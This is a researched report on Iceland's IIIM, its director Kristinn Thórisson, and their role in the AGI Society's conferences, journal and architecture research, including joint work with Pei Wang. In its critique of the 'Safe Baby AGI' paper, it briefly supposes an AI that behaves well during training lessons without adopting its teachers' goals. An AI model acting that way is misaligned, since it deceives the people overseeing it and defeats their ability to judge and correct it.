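# The Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM) in the AGI research community

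## What IIIM is, and what the AGI research community is

The Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM; in Icelandic, Vitvélastofnun Íslands) is a small non-profit research institute in Reykjavik. Kristinn R. Thórisson, a professor of computer science at Reykjavik University, founded it in 2009 and directs it. The institute does applied work in artificial intelligence (AI) and automation for Icelandic companies and public bodies. Thórisson and some of his colleagues also belong to a small international community that pursues artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and perform a wide range of tasks at or above human level. This community uses "AGI" for its research field as well as its goal, and the field had its own conference and journal before the large technology companies adopted the term.

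### How AGI became the name of a field

People took up the name AGI because they were unhappy with where AI had gone. They saw the field's original aim as a thinking machine with general abilities comparable to those of the human mind, but most AI researchers had since moved to programs for a single domain or problem, such as chess. The editors of the Journal of Artificial General Intelligence (JAGI) write that because of this shift, "it has become necessary to use a new name" for work that still pursues the original aim. They mention "Strong AI" and "Human-level AI" as similar labels.

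The group first met at a workshop on 20–21 May 2006. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists the location as Washington, DC, but Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur who helped organise the workshop, gives it as nearby Bethesda, Maryland. Goertzel and Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia, made a modest case for the workshop in *Advances in artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Wang, 2006), which they co-edited. They conceded that nobody had yet written a program with even roughly human-level general intelligence, but argued that researchers now had enough intellectual tools to think about one in detail and make serious attempts at designing it. In November 2006, Springer published a book with the new name as its title, Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2006).

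A larger and more formal meeting, AGI-08, followed at the University of Memphis on 1–3 March 2008. In his *ANNOUNCEMENT* (2007), Goertzel invited non-academics as well as researchers, and hoped the conference would help in "crystallizing AGI as a coherent and critical field of research". Stan Franklin, who wrote *Artificial Minds*, chaired the meeting, and the organisers accepted 49 papers.

### The AGI Society, its conference and its journal

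The AGI Society is a non-profit organisation registered in the US state of Delaware. According to the AGI Society's *Governance*, its first board of directors formed in September 2011, shortly after the Society itself, with Goertzel as chair, Wang as vice chair and Thórisson among the other six members. The AGI Society's *Leadership & Board* listed six directors in 2026, all from the original eight. The Society's stated purposes, in the AGI Society's *About*, are to help AGI researchers cooperate, promote the study and design of AGI systems, hold conferences, publish, and spread knowledge of the subject. It asks the public for donations, including in cryptocurrency. More recently, it has added local chapters, where people from different professions meet to discuss general intelligence, and has described its mission as helping society through the transition to AGI. Goertzel is unusually central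 to these activities. He also leads the SingularityNET Foundation and the OpenCog Foundation, according to TWIML AI's *Ben Goertzel*, and the organisers of the 2026 conference took questions about submissions at a SingularityNET address.

The annual AGI conference is older than the AGI Society, which now runs it. The organisers scheduled the nineteenth meeting, named AGI-26 after its year, for 27–30 July 2026 at San Francisco State University. The Society's call for papers, *AGI-26*, describes the series as the only major one devoted wholly to creating AI with general intelligence at the human level and beyond. Authors may submit a full paper of up to fifteen pages, or a four-page communication that can be a position paper or a report of preliminary results. Topics range from robotics and reinforcement learning to the philosophy of AI, and the organisers welcome different interpretations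 of "AGI" itself. The Society's *The 19th Annual AGI Conference* puts the top paper prize of 2025 at $1,250 and yearly attendance at over 500, including online participants. It is a specialist meeting, whereas the biggest machine-learning conferences draw well over ten thousand people, but its past speakers include Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

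JAGI, the Society's journal, began publication in December 2009. It is peer-reviewed and free to read, and Wang is its editor-in-chief. The editors want work directed at the long-term goal of general intelligence rather than at immediate applications. A paper may cover a detail of one system, but it must explain how that detail bears on intelligence as a whole, for instance by discussing whether the technique would extend to other tasks or larger problems. The editors accept symbolic, statistical, neural, evolutionary and robotic approaches because they consider the field still young. They report only that the rejection rate is more than 30 percent. The journal is scheduled to publish two issues a year, and it was still running in 2026, with Volume 16, Issue 1 dated May of that year.

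### Cognitive architectures

Much of the community's work concerns cognitive architectures, which are designs for a whole mind in software, with memory, learning, attention and reasoning in one system. Unlike the designer of a single-purpose program such as a speech recogniser or a route planner, the designer of an architecture has to decide how these parts work together: what the system attends to when it cannot process everything, how a new observation changes what it already believes, and when it should stop reasoning and act. According to *Evolving Cognitive Architectures* (2026), most work of this kind models cognitive functions, and designers draw on psychology and neurophysiology to choose components, such as a buffer for recent episodes.

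On his university page, Thórisson defends the whole-system approach by comparing the mind to a car engine. An engine needs many closely coordinated mechanisms to run, and he sees no reason to expect a mind to need fewer. He guesses that human-like thought depends on dozens of principles, if not hundreds. On this view, a researcher who perfects one mechanism in isolation learns little about the mind, because much of how a mind works depends on interactions among its parts. The argument relies heavily on the analogy. It makes a single master principle look unlikely, but it does not rule out that one general learning method, at a large enough scale, could produce many of the mechanisms without anyone designing them.

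Three of this community's architectures matter most for IIIM's place in it. AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture), which Thórisson's team built with foreign partners, starts with a small amount of knowledge and a few goals, and extends its own program from experience. NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System) is Wang's design for a general-purpose system that learns by reasoning. OpenCog, the project most closely tied to Goertzel, is an open-source framework in which several learning and reasoning methods share one store of knowledge.

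### The companies that also pursue AGI

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other large developers now also name AGI as their aim, and people today mostly encounter the term in connection with them. The AGI Society welcomes the change, describing AGI as once a fringe idea and now the defining goal of AI. But the companies share the older community's term more than its methods. They train very large neural networks on huge amounts of data, and have the money to do so. Researchers in the older community work mostly in universities, small firms and foundations, and many of them start by designing an architecture.

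Thórisson is among those who think the companies' method is mistaken. IIIM's news item *Computer Weekly* summarises a 2022 paper in which he and Henry Minsky, a co-founder of Leela AI, argued that the focus on deep neural networks was holding the field back. According to Thórisson, such networks depend entirely on statistical patterns. Even when the training data contain information about causes, he says, a network cannot reliably distinguish a causal connection from a coincidental one, so it cannot alert users when its output is made up. He and Minsky wanted a single architecture that represents causes and builds its knowledge piece by piece. In 2023 Thórisson predicted that new methods would overtake neural networks within three decades. Most of that period remains, but the neural networks of 2026 are far more capable than those he was criticising, and the strongest AI systems are still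 built on neural networks.

The AGI research community and the AI companies do overlap. Tatiana Shavrina, a research manager at Meta, gave a keynote at the 2025 AGI conference, and the speakers for 2026 included researchers from Google DeepMind, according to Invezz's *AGI-26 brings top researchers together to debate future of AI* (2026). Reinforcement learning, which the companies' laboratories use widely, is among the conference's regular topics. Even so, evidence of IIIM's standing in the AGI Society is not evidence that it influenced the companies' systems.

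### The institute

Thórisson told the *Reykjavík Grapevine*, in *The Rise Of The Machines* (2016), that the groundwork for IIIM went back to 2004 and 2005. In 2005 he also co-founded the Center for Analysis and Design of Intelligent Agents (CADIA), Reykjavik University's AI laboratory. IIIM was founded in 2009 with government money. IIIM's *A Bridge between Academia and Industry* states that the institute received about a third of the largest research award in Icelandic history; the other recipients were a geothermal research cluster and a centre for research on gender equality. IIIM's founding members were CADIA, the university's School of Computer Science and the video game company CCP.

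Companies plan their products about three years ahead, while academic theory may take more than nine years to find a use. IIIM was meant to work on the years between. Rannís described the plan in *Three programs given STPC grants*, its official announcement of the award. Industrial members would bring practical problems, and universities would supply doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and faculty. Every subscribing member would have access to all the research at all times. Sponsorship, competitive grants and consulting would fund the work. About 60 percent of the projects would answer outside needs, and 40 percent would come from the institute's own interests. Thórisson gave Allan (2015) the same rationale in *Master and Servant*, an article in *Iceland Review*, saying that academics think ten years ahead and that a company that kept to their timetable would go under within one.

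In its industrial work, IIIM and the firm Rögg developed software that locates lost hikers from a Coast Guard helicopter. For Össur, a maker of prostheses, IIIM analysed how AI could improve the control of artificial limbs. It also helped the start-up Mesher, whose phone app assists people in buying clothes online, to turn its technical problems into research projects. The National Commissioner of Police has also been a partner. These accounts come from IIIM itself, with testimonials from satisfied clients, so they are better evidence of what the institute did than of how well it did it. Its European work includes a European Research Council grant, shared with a professor at Reykjavik University, for a computer simulation of the causes of teenage substance abuse. Since 2015, IIIM has refused to develop robotic technology for military operations, as Robohub's *Icelandic research institute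 unveils ethical robotics policy* (2015) reported.

AGI is only part of this. IIIM's table of its expertise lists AGI as one of ten entries under artificial intelligence, alongside speech recognition and computer vision. The staff is also small. IIIM's *People*, undated but online in 2026, has ten names under leadership and staff, including two affiliates with careers elsewhere, one of whom is Wang. Of the other eight, IIIM describes Thórisson as leading the AERA research and one senior scientist, Jeff Thompson, as working on self-programming and causal reasoning, both central to AERA. The remaining six have mainly applied or technical duties, or no stated specialty. IIIM lists about 25 former staff members and interns as alumni.

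There is little evidence of what the institute did in 2026. Its website was online, and IIIM had revised its description of itself after November 2024, since the text cites a government action plan from that month as one of four reports that benefited from the institute's experience. EURIDICE, a European education project, lists IIIM as a partner for lectures and professional training but gives no date. Thórisson remained on the AGI Society's board. These facts are consistent with IIIM still being active, but none of them shows a particular IIIM project or paper from 2026.

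### Thórisson, CADIA and the question of credit

Thórisson has worked on AI in universities and companies for more than three decades. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he developed software characters that communicate with people through several channels at once. He later worked with Honda on a cognitive architecture that let its humanoid robot ASIMO play board games with children. Since then, he has mainly researched AERA and what he calls constructivist AI, in which systems start small and build and revise their own structure instead of being extended by hand like conventional software.

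Thórisson holds two posts, so it is hard to say what belongs to IIIM. The profile *Kristinn R. Thórisson* in Loop, a directory of researchers, lists his professorship at Reykjavik University as his primary position and the directorship of IIIM after it. The AGI Society listed him on its 2022 committee under Reykjavik University alone, but gave both affiliations for his 2025 keynote. Another keynote speaker from Reykjavik at the 2025 conference, the doctoral student Leonard M. Eberding, was listed under CADIA only. The *Grapevine* mistakenly called Thórisson a professor at the University of Iceland, which is a different institution.

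The overlap goes beyond one man, and much of it is deliberate, since the founding plan had the universities supply the institute with researchers. CADIA's director, Yngvi Björnsson, advises IIIM, and another CADIA professor, Hannes H. Vilhjálmsson, sits on its board of directors. Arash Sheikhlar earned his doctorate at Reykjavik University before he became a developer at IIIM. Many of Thórisson's co-authors have belonged to CADIA but not to IIIM, and papers often list both. Crediting all of this work to IIIM would overstate its record, but counting only papers that list no other institution would leave out most of its research. Wang is an affiliate of IIIM, but NARS is his own work and his post is at Temple University.

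Each work is best credited to the affiliation printed on it, even if the same person used a different one a year earlier. If a work lists both IIIM and CADIA, or if people from both worked together and nothing shows who did what, the credit goes to "the Icelandic group", meaning the researchers at both places.

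## IIIM researchers in the AGI conferences

The AGI conference publishes its papers in a yearly volume that names its editors and authors. Thórisson appears in these volumes from 2011 onwards, mostly as an author and twice as an editor. Colleagues and students from Reykjavik also appear, usually as his co-authors. The volumes are good evidence of how much the Icelandic group took part, but weaker evidence of what IIIM did as an institute, because several of these people worked at CADIA.

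### AGI-11 at Google

Google hosted the fourth AGI conference, AGI-11, in Mountain View, California, on 3–6 August 2011, according to AGI Conference's announcement, *The Fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*. The programme included a workshop on self-programming, which is a system's ability to write and change the programs that produce its behaviour.

Thórisson edited the proceedings with Moshe Looks and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked at IDSIA, an AI laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland. Thórisson may also have chaired the meeting, but the organisers' announcement names no chair. According to Springer's description, the volume has 28 full and 26 short papers, chosen from 103 submissions, but Springer's and dblp's tables of contents each list only 51 papers.

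The papers covered a wide range of topics. Schmidhuber and four colleagues wrote about fast deep neural networks for machine vision, a year before such networks became the standard approach. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, contributed a paper on complex value systems. Thórisson was an author of only one of the 51 papers, written with five colleagues about an architecture that learns to solve problems from demonstrations, while Schmidhuber was an author of six. Thórisson's part in AGI-11 was therefore mainly editorial. Editors of conference proceedings usually have a say in which papers get in, so the role suggests that the organisers trusted his judgement across the field, not only in his own specialty.

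### The board seat and the editorships

Thórisson and Looks both joined the AGI Society's first board a month after the conference. All the original members except Looks and Itamar Arel appear on the Society's 2026 list. Thórisson's presence on both lists, fifteen years apart, suggests that he has remained committed to the Society and that it has continued to accept him. The lists don't show how much he influenced its decisions, and Goertzel was chair at both dates.

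The editorships show more clearly how the work was divided. dblp's *Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* lists the editors of all fifteen conferences from 2011 to 2025. Goertzel edited or co-edited the proceedings of ten of them, and Matthew Iklé, the Society's treasurer, those of six. Thórisson is one of the people who run the conference, but he edited or co-edited the proceedings of only two, AGI-11 and AGI-24.

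A third volume with an editor from Reykjavik was the proceedings of AGI-15 in Berlin, which Jordi Bieger co-edited with Goertzel and Alexey Potapov. Bieger was early in his career, and a year later he presented his doctoral research proposal, on how to teach an AI, at AGI-16 in New York. IIIM (2016) called him "CADIA's Jordi Bieger" in its news item on AGI-16, so credit for the editorship belongs more to CADIA than to IIIM.

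According to the same news item, Thórisson, who held no editorial post for AGI-16, gave three talks there, one on a new theory of understanding and meaning, and co-organised a workshop on environments and evaluations for AGI. Julian Togelius was the invited presenter.

### The 2012 attention paper and the Kurzweil prizes

*On Attention Mechanisms for AGI Architectures*, by Helgi Páll Helgason, Eric Nivel and Thórisson (dblp, *5. AGI 2012*), was the group's one paper at AGI-12 in Oxford. It presented a design for an attention mechanism.

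In a cognitive architecture, an attention mechanism allocates limited computing time. A robot in a busy street receives far more sound and video than it can analyse before it has to move, and it also has memories and unfinished plans it could process. The mechanism has to rank the incoming data, so that the robot analyses an approaching car before a shop window, and the robot's own processes, so that route planning pauses when braking becomes urgent. The robot's current goals can determine part of this ranking, but a robot that attended only to what is relevant to its goals would miss the unexpected, so the mechanism must also let surprising events interrupt. The ranking must be quick to compute, or it would use up the time it is supposed to save.

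This is broader than the "attention" operation in today's language models, which determines how strongly one part of a text affects the processing of another. Goertzel and Iklé, also in the AGI community, worked on the same problem and co-wrote papers on attention allocation for AGI-11, AGI-14 and AGI-16. The Icelandic paper is subtitled *A Design Proposal*, so it is evidence of the group's ideas but not of a working system.

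It is not established that this paper won a Kurzweil prize, an award named after the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, but the Icelandic group's share in a 2013 prize is certain. Kühnberger, Rudolph and Wang (2013), in *Report on the Sixth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, wrote that the AGI-13 organisers gave two Kurzweil prizes, one for the best paper and one for the best idea, as previous conferences had done, but they did not name the earlier winners. The 2013 prize for the best idea went to *Resource-Bounded Machines Are Motivated to Be Effective, Efficient, and Curious*, by Bas Steunebrink, Jan Koutník, Thórisson, Nivel and Schmidhuber. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber were at IDSIA, so the Icelandic group shares the credit. The prize for the best paper went to Claes Strannegård and colleagues for work on Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of how briefly a program can describe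 something.

The organisers of AGI-13, at Peking University in Beijing, scheduled all the talks in a single track, so speakers did not have to compete with parallel sessions. Kühnberger and colleagues thought this suited the community because it encouraged discussion across specialties. Their summary of the session on programming and language gave three examples of interesting talks, including one on Replicode, the programming approach that Nivel and Thórisson presented for control systems.

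### AGI-24 in Seattle

Thórisson edited the proceedings of AGI-24, held at the University of Washington in August 2024, with Peter Isaev and Arash Sheikhlar. Isaev had published on NARS, Wang's reasoning system, and Sheikhlar had written papers with Thórisson on causal generalisation. The conference theme was "Understanding Artificial General Intelligence". The volume has 25 papers from 55 submissions. Thórisson had long been interested in understanding and meaning, and he and Gregorio Talevi contributed a theory of how autonomous systems, natural or artificial, generate meaning.

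The group also won two prizes, according to the AGI Conference website. Sheikhlar and Thórisson won the $1,250 Kurzweil Prize for the best AGI paper for *Causal Generalization via Goal-Driven Analogy*. Leonard Eberding, Jeff Thompson and Thórisson won the $1,000 AGI Society Prize for a paper on planning by argument and on systems that generate their own explanations. Thórisson was an author of three of the 25 papers and two of the four prizewinning papers.

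This is the strongest single sign that the community valued the group's recent research, but the two winners of the top prize were also two of the volume's three editors. Conferences often handle such conflicts by having other people decide, and that may have happened here, but the conference's announcement does not name the judges. The prizes are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the authors had held no office that year.

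None of the fifteen keynote speakers listed on the website came from the Icelandic group. The speakers included François Chollet, then at Google, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the neuroscientist Christof Koch.

### AGI-25 in Reykjavik

A year later, on 10–13 August 2025, Reykjavik University hosted the conference. The AGI Conference website lists the university as the venue but names no local organisers, and it mentions IIIM only in Thórisson's affiliation. Having a long-serving board member on the faculty probably helped bring the conference to Iceland, but there is no firm evidence of what IIIM itself contributed.

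The twelve keynote speakers included Thórisson, Eberding, Richard Sutton, the biologist Michael Levin and Henry Minsky, who co-wrote Thórisson's case against relying on deep neural networks. The keynote is a sign of Thórisson's standing, though organisers often invite speakers from the host university. Eberding was still a doctoral student, as was another keynote speaker, Faezeh Habibi, which suggests that the organisers did not reserve these talks for established figures.

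The proceedings were much larger than the previous year's, with 72 papers in two volumes. The editors were Iklé, Anton Kolonin and Michael Bennett, none of them from the host city. Thórisson co-wrote two of the papers. He wrote *Bad Reasoners, the Turing Trap and the Problem of Artificial Dualism* with Gonçalo Hora de Carvalho. The other, written with Chloe Schaff, is about "synthetic engineers", particularly the requirements that follow from the conceptual stage of engineering design.

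### AGI-26 in San Francisco

The group was less visible at AGI-26, in July 2026. The AGI Society's *Events* page advertised Goertzel, Karl Friston, Alison Gopnik, Neil Gershenfeld, Marcus, Joscha Bach and Levin "and more". A pre-event version of the society's conference website listed Thórisson and Eberding only among the previous year's keynote speakers. Neither source gave the full programme, so Thórisson or Eberding could still have spoken.

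None of the four editors of the AGI-26 proceedings, Iklé, Arthur Franz, Andrew Kemendo and Haley Lowy, is known to belong to the group. According to the publisher's description, the proceedings contain 60 full papers from 167 submissions, an acceptance rate of 36 percent, compared with 45 percent at AGI-24. The description does not list authors, so it is unclear whether any of the papers came from Iceland. Thórisson's seat on the board is the only definite link between the group and the Society in 2026.

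### The group's share of the papers

The table shows how many papers in twelve years' proceedings list Thórisson as an author. The counts are original to this report and based on dblp's tables of contents. Each paper counts once, however many authors it has.

| Conference | Papers | With Thórisson | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-11 | 51 | 1 | 2.0% |
| AGI-12 | 38 | 1 | 2.6% |
| AGI-13 | 23 | 3 | 13.0% |
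| AGI-14 | 30 | 2 | 6.7% |
| AGI-15 | 41 | 3 | 7.3% |
| AGI-16 | 36 | 3 | 8.3% |
| AGI-19 | 21 | 1 | 4.8% |
| AGI-21 | 36 | 3 | 8.3% |
| AGI-22 | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| AGI-23 | 36 | 3 | 8.3% |
| AGI-24 | 25 | 3 | 12.0% |
| AGI-25, Part I and Part II | 72 | 2 | 2.8% |
| Total | 453 | 25 | 5.5% |

He also had at least one paper in each of two years missing from the table. At AGI-18 he and Bieger had a paper on analysing tasks in order to teach a learning system, and at AGI-20 he and seven co-authors had one on error correction for AI safety.

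With 25 papers, Thórisson has been one of the conference's most regular contributors. In the same twelve years' proceedings, Goertzel, who chairs the Society, was an author of 27 papers and Wang of 16. Thórisson and Wang wrote three papers together, which are counted for both.

From 2014 to 2021 he and his students wrote repeatedly about how to teach and evaluate AI systems, and argued that the field needs a "task theory", a systematic way to describe the tasks it sets for machines. From 2021 they wrote more about causal reasoning, and from 2023 about systems that explain their own behaviour.

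The yearly percentages are less informative than the total. At AGI-24, one paper more or less would have moved the share by four percentage points. The share fell from 12 percent in 2024 to 2.8 percent in 2025 mostly because the proceedings nearly tripled in size. The number of papers with Thórisson as an author only dropped from three to two.

Counting only Thórisson's papers could miss Icelandic authors who published without him, and dblp does not show affiliations in these lists to rule this out. At AGI-24 and AGI-25, however, every paper by a known member of the Reykjavik group also has Thórisson as an author. Wang had one further paper in each year, and counting him as a member of the group would raise the figures to 4 of 25 and 3 of 72. At AGI-19, David Kremelberg, who had written with Thórisson in 2016, published a paper alone, and counting it would raise that year's figure from one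 to two. An Icelandic name does not establish where an author worked, so it is unclear whether to count Sindri Magnússon, who co-wrote an AGI-23 paper comparing NARS with reinforcement learning.

The method also favors large collaborations. *Bounded Seed-AGI*, from AGI-14, has twelve authors, several from partner institutions abroad, but counts as much as a paper that Thórisson wrote with one student. If each paper's credit is split equally among its authors, his two papers that year, one with twelve authors and one with three, count as 1/12 + 1/3 = 5/12 of a paper, and his share of AGI-14 falls from 6.7 percent to 1.4 percent.

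Paper counts measure how often a group publishes at one specialist conference, not whether other researchers used the work. They also leave out service to the conference. Thórisson had no paper at AGI-22 but sat on its committee, and Eberding gave a keynote at AGI-25 without a paper in the proceedings. According to AGI Conference's *Schedule* for AGI-17, Bieger chaired the session on architectures, whose speakers included Goertzel and Wang. The counts exclude everything the group published elsewhere, including in the Society's journal.

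## Journal issues and joint work with Pei Wang

Much of the Icelandic group's work for JAGI involved Pei Wang. He and Thórisson organised a workshop in 2011, edited a special issue of the journal in 2012 and have written papers together since, most recently in 2025.

### Self-programming

IIIM held its workshop on self-programming on the morning of 4 August 2011, during AGI-11. Thórisson, Wang and IIIM's Deon Garrett organised it, and seven authors presented papers. Programmers cannot foresee every task that a general system will meet, so the system has to work out some of its behaviour itself. In IIIM's *Call for Papers*, the organisers used "self-programming" for any such ability. They counted search, planning, reinforcement learning and even robots that simply react to their surroundings, and they added that systems often achieve self-programming through learning. This definition is so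 broad that it is hard to see what the new term adds.

Goertzel took up this problem at the workshop, where one topic of his talk was what distinction, if any, to draw between self-programming and conventional ideas of learning, according to IIIM's *Summary of Workshop on Self-Programming, 2011*. IIIM's *AGI-11 Workshop* page lists his paper as "Self-Programming = Learning about Intelligence-Critical System Features". He thus treated self-programming as a kind of learning, about the parts of the system that its intelligence depends on. Wang's title, "Behavioral Self-Programming by Reasoning", emphasised the method instead. The two positions are compatible, since NARS learns by reasoning, but Goertzel and Wang seem to draw the boundary of self-programming in different places. A robot that reasons out a new sequence of movements for stacking boxes has programmed its own behaviour, in the sense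 of Wang's title, but may have learned nothing about what makes it intelligent.

The special issue of JAGI followed in December 2012, edited by Thórisson, Eric Nivel, Ricardo Sanz of the Technical University of Madrid, and Wang. Three of its four papers came from workshop speakers, including Wang. In their editorial, *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*, Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012) defined self-programming more narrowly than the call for papers had, as a process that takes a set of actions and a goal and produces a program, composed of those actions, that should satisfy the goal. Designers provide the principles for making programs, but the system decides the details while it runs, based on its experience.

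Soar, a cognitive architecture that researchers have developed since the 1980s, meets this definition. When Soar has solved a problem by breaking it into smaller ones, it can store the solution as a new rule that no programmer wrote and apply it directly next time. This is called chunking. The editors' counterexample was C4.5, a learning algorithm that builds a classifier from examples. It could use old loan records to work out a series of tests for sorting new applicants. The editors granted that the result is a program, but C4.5 does not compose it from a set of available actions and cannot adapt to input beyond the limits that its programmer set. They also excluded reactive robots, which produce no reusable programs. They therefore answered Goertzel's question by saying that only some learning is self-programming. The boundary is still unclear, because someone could describe each test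 in a C4.5 classifier as an action.

The editors distinguished three levels of self-programming. A system at the first level combines the basic actions it was given, and one at the second also creates new basic actions. A system at the third can change the principles by which it does both. Each level adds flexibility but makes the system less stable and harder to analyse. The editors admitted that self-programming alone leaves a system worse off than a conventional one, because more can go wrong. They still defended it, arguing that hand-coding was unlikely ever to produce human-level generality.

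That argument left out a third possibility, learning that only changes a program's parameters. The editors held that this is not self-programming, yet developers train large neural networks this way, and these have become far more general than any system in the special issue. Such networks now also write and run their own programs, so self-programming may turn out to be a result of general ability rather than a precondition for it. The workshop had already raised the question of whether self-programming can help create an AGI, or whether a system needs human-level intelligence before it can make use of self-programming.

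### The 2012 review of architectures

In the previous issue of JAGI, Thórisson and his doctoral student Helgi Páll Helgason compared nine cognitive architectures in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (2012). They asked how well each would suit an exploration robot that might land anywhere from the Amazon to Mars. The robot has general goals and some general knowledge but no advance information about its destination, which its makers don't know either.

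They drew four criteria from this example. The robot must act in real time, since a threat can develop while it is still thinking. It must manage its resources through an attention mechanism. It must learn, and it should also be capable of meta-learning, which means improving how it learns and controls itself. They gave up to five points for each criterion. The table shows their verdicts in shortened form and the total out of 20.

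| Architecture | Real time | Resources | Learning | Meta-learning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ikon Flux | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 17 |
| CLARION | Limited | Some | Yes | No | 15 |
| LIDA | Limited | Some | Yes | No | 15 |
| NARS | Yes | Some | Yes | No | 15 |
| OSCAR | Yes | No | Yes | Partial | 9 |
| Ymir | Yes | Yes | Add-on only | No | 8 |
| Soar | No | No | Yes | No | 7 |
| AKIRA | No | Yes | Partial | No | 7 |
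| ACT-R | No | No | Yes | No | 6 |

The winner, Ikon Flux, was the work of Nivel at Reykjavik University and one of the main sources of AERA. The authors called its score only "indicative", since Ikon Flux had not yet had a rigorous evaluation and nobody had demonstrated its learning or meta-learning. Ymir, which Thórisson had designed for conversational characters, came sixth, so the authors were not simply favouring their own side. But Ymir was also their example of the hand-built approach that Thórisson had by then rejected, so its low score also supported his case.

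The points don't follow closely from the verdicts. CLARION and LIDA each have one plain "yes" and 15 points, while OSCAR and Ymir each have two plain "yes" verdicts and about half as many points. The paper describes the scores as a best effort, and the ranking is best read as informed opinion.

Their criticism of individual designs is more useful. They argued that Soar is built on the assumption that it will always have enough computing power to process everything it receives. It works in a fixed cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, and when it can't select an action, it stops to split the problem up while the world keeps changing. Adding processors would not help much, because the cycle runs one step at a time. They concluded that Soar could not operate in real time without becoming a different architecture.

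They doubted that an architecture like Ymir could ever improve itself, partly because it would have to write C++ or Lisp about as well as human programmers, which no machine could do at the time. They therefore preferred architectures made of very small, simple parts that a system can more easily inspect and rearrange. AI systems now write C++ well, so small parts are no longer the only plausible route to self-modification, though they may still be easier to analyse.

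JAGI also published a commentary on the review and the authors' response, both of which appear in Thórisson's *Selected Publications & Presentations*.

### Where NARS and AERA agree and differ

Wang built NARS on the assumption that an intelligent system never has enough knowledge or resources. As he explains in his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, the hardware of any real machine can hold only so much data and process it only so fast. NARS therefore has no axioms (statements it can never revise). Each belief has two numbers based on the evidence so far. If *w* is the amount of evidence and *w*⁺ is the part that supports the belief, its frequency is *w*⁺/*w* and its confidence is *w*/(*w* + *k*), where *k* is a constant, usually 1. After one black raven, the belief that ravens are black has a frequency of 1 but a confidence of only 0.5. After ten ravens, nine of them black,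 the frequency is 0.9 and the confidence is about 0.91. New evidence can always change both numbers, and confidence never reaches 1.

NARS treats computing time similarly. Each task has an urgency, which fades at a rate set by a second number, its durability. Tasks compete for processing, and NARS eventually drops those that keep losing. It produces an answer early and improves it for as long as the task stays competitive, without calculating in advance how long the problem will take.

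AERA's designers started from much the same assumption. In the editorial on self-programming, Thórisson and colleagues compared seven approaches on seven design questions. Only NARS and Ikon Flux had the same answer to every question. For instance, both systems work with limited time and memory, can build programs out of other programs, and can develop goals that become logically independent of the original ones. The creators of both systems were among the editors and may have chosen questions on which they already agreed, but the match is still a fair summary of what the two approaches had in common.

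The differences come out in the 2012 review, where Thórisson and Helgason compared NARS with Ikon Flux:

- **Time.** NARS placed events relative to one another, such as one before another. Ikon Flux could also reason about absolute times, which is better for precise deadlines.
- **Priorities.** Users had to supply the initial priority of each task they gave NARS, while Ikon Flux ranked data and processes itself.
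- **Skills.** Commands to motors were an awkward fit for NARS's logical language. Ikon Flux learned models that work in both directions, predicting what an action will cause and finding actions that would bring about a desired result.
- **Self-change.** The learning and control mechanisms of NARS were fixed. Ikon Flux was designed to model its own operation and rebuild its own structure.

The deepest of these differences is over how much a system should be able to change itself. Wang looks for one set of reasoning rules general enough to stay fixed while everything the system believes changes, whereas Thórisson wants as little as possible to stay fixed. Fixed rules make a system easier to understand and test, but any flaw in them is permanent. Thórisson's approach allows such flaws to be repaired, but it risks the instability that he and his co-editors had warned about.

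The comparison describes NARS as it was in 2012. Wang and his colleagues have since published on self-awareness and self-control in NARS, on real-time reasoning and on causal inference, so some of the gaps may have narrowed.

### The joint papers

Wang's *Curriculum Vitae* lists nine publications with Thórisson, including the 2012 editorial. The first research paper, for AGI-13, was about heuristics for making decisions in real-world environments. Hugo Latapie was the lead author of three later papers, from 2021 to 2023, including one that proposed a framework for AGI and one on the role of attention in perception.

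*What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?* (2014), a position paper by Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson for a special session at AGI-14, is the fullest statement of what Wang and Thórisson agree on. Wang and his co-authors argued that cognitive science, like AI, had given up studying minds in general and now dealt mainly with human psychology. They objected above all to the idea that an intelligent system solves a problem by following a fixed algorithm. A sorting program treats the same list the same way every time, but a person who meets the same problem twice may handle it differently, having learned something in between or having less time. The three accepted that each small step follows an algorithm, but argued that the whole process does not, because the choice of steps depends on circumstances that rarely or never recur.

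A computer scientist could reply that a program with a memory is still a program, and that its past experience is part of its input. The authors partly conceded this, writing that if people insist on the word "algorithm", then each attempt at a problem follows its own algorithm, used only once. This reduces their argument to practical advice to study how a system behaves over its whole history, instead of testing it on one isolated problem at a time.

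Bieger, Thórisson and Wang applied similar reasoning to safety in the four-page *Safe Baby AGI* (2015), a reply to people who wanted to slow AGI research until theorists could guarantee a safe result. The paper argued that an AGI would keep learning in an unpredictable world, so its design would not fully determine its behaviour, and no proof about the design could guarantee safety. But an AGI would start out like a baby, knowing little and able to do little harm. The paper concluded that the best hope for a safe AGI was to educate it well.

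The first step is weaker than it seems, because engineers often prove limited facts about machines in unpredictable surroundings, for example that a controller will never open two valves at once. Such partial guarantees could be valuable for an AGI too. The second step depends on the system developing slowly. A system that developed quickly might stop being harmless before its teachers had finished, and companies today release models that are already highly capable. Teachers also see only the system's behaviour, and it can behave well in lessons without having adopted their goals.

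*Cumulative Learning* (2019), by Thórisson, Bieger, Xiang Li and Wang, defines the kind of learning that lets a pupil build on earlier lessons. According to the abstract in Thórisson's publication list, a cumulative learner uses what it knows efficiently while learning new things, and widens its knowledge and abilities step by step. It also has to avoid "catastrophic forgetting", a familiar problem with neural networks in which training on a new task destroys an old skill. A household robot that can open drawers should learn to open cupboards faster as a result, and should still be able to open drawers afterwards. Researchers had studied many of these abilities separately, but the paper reports few demonstrations of cumulative learning and no generally accepted definition.

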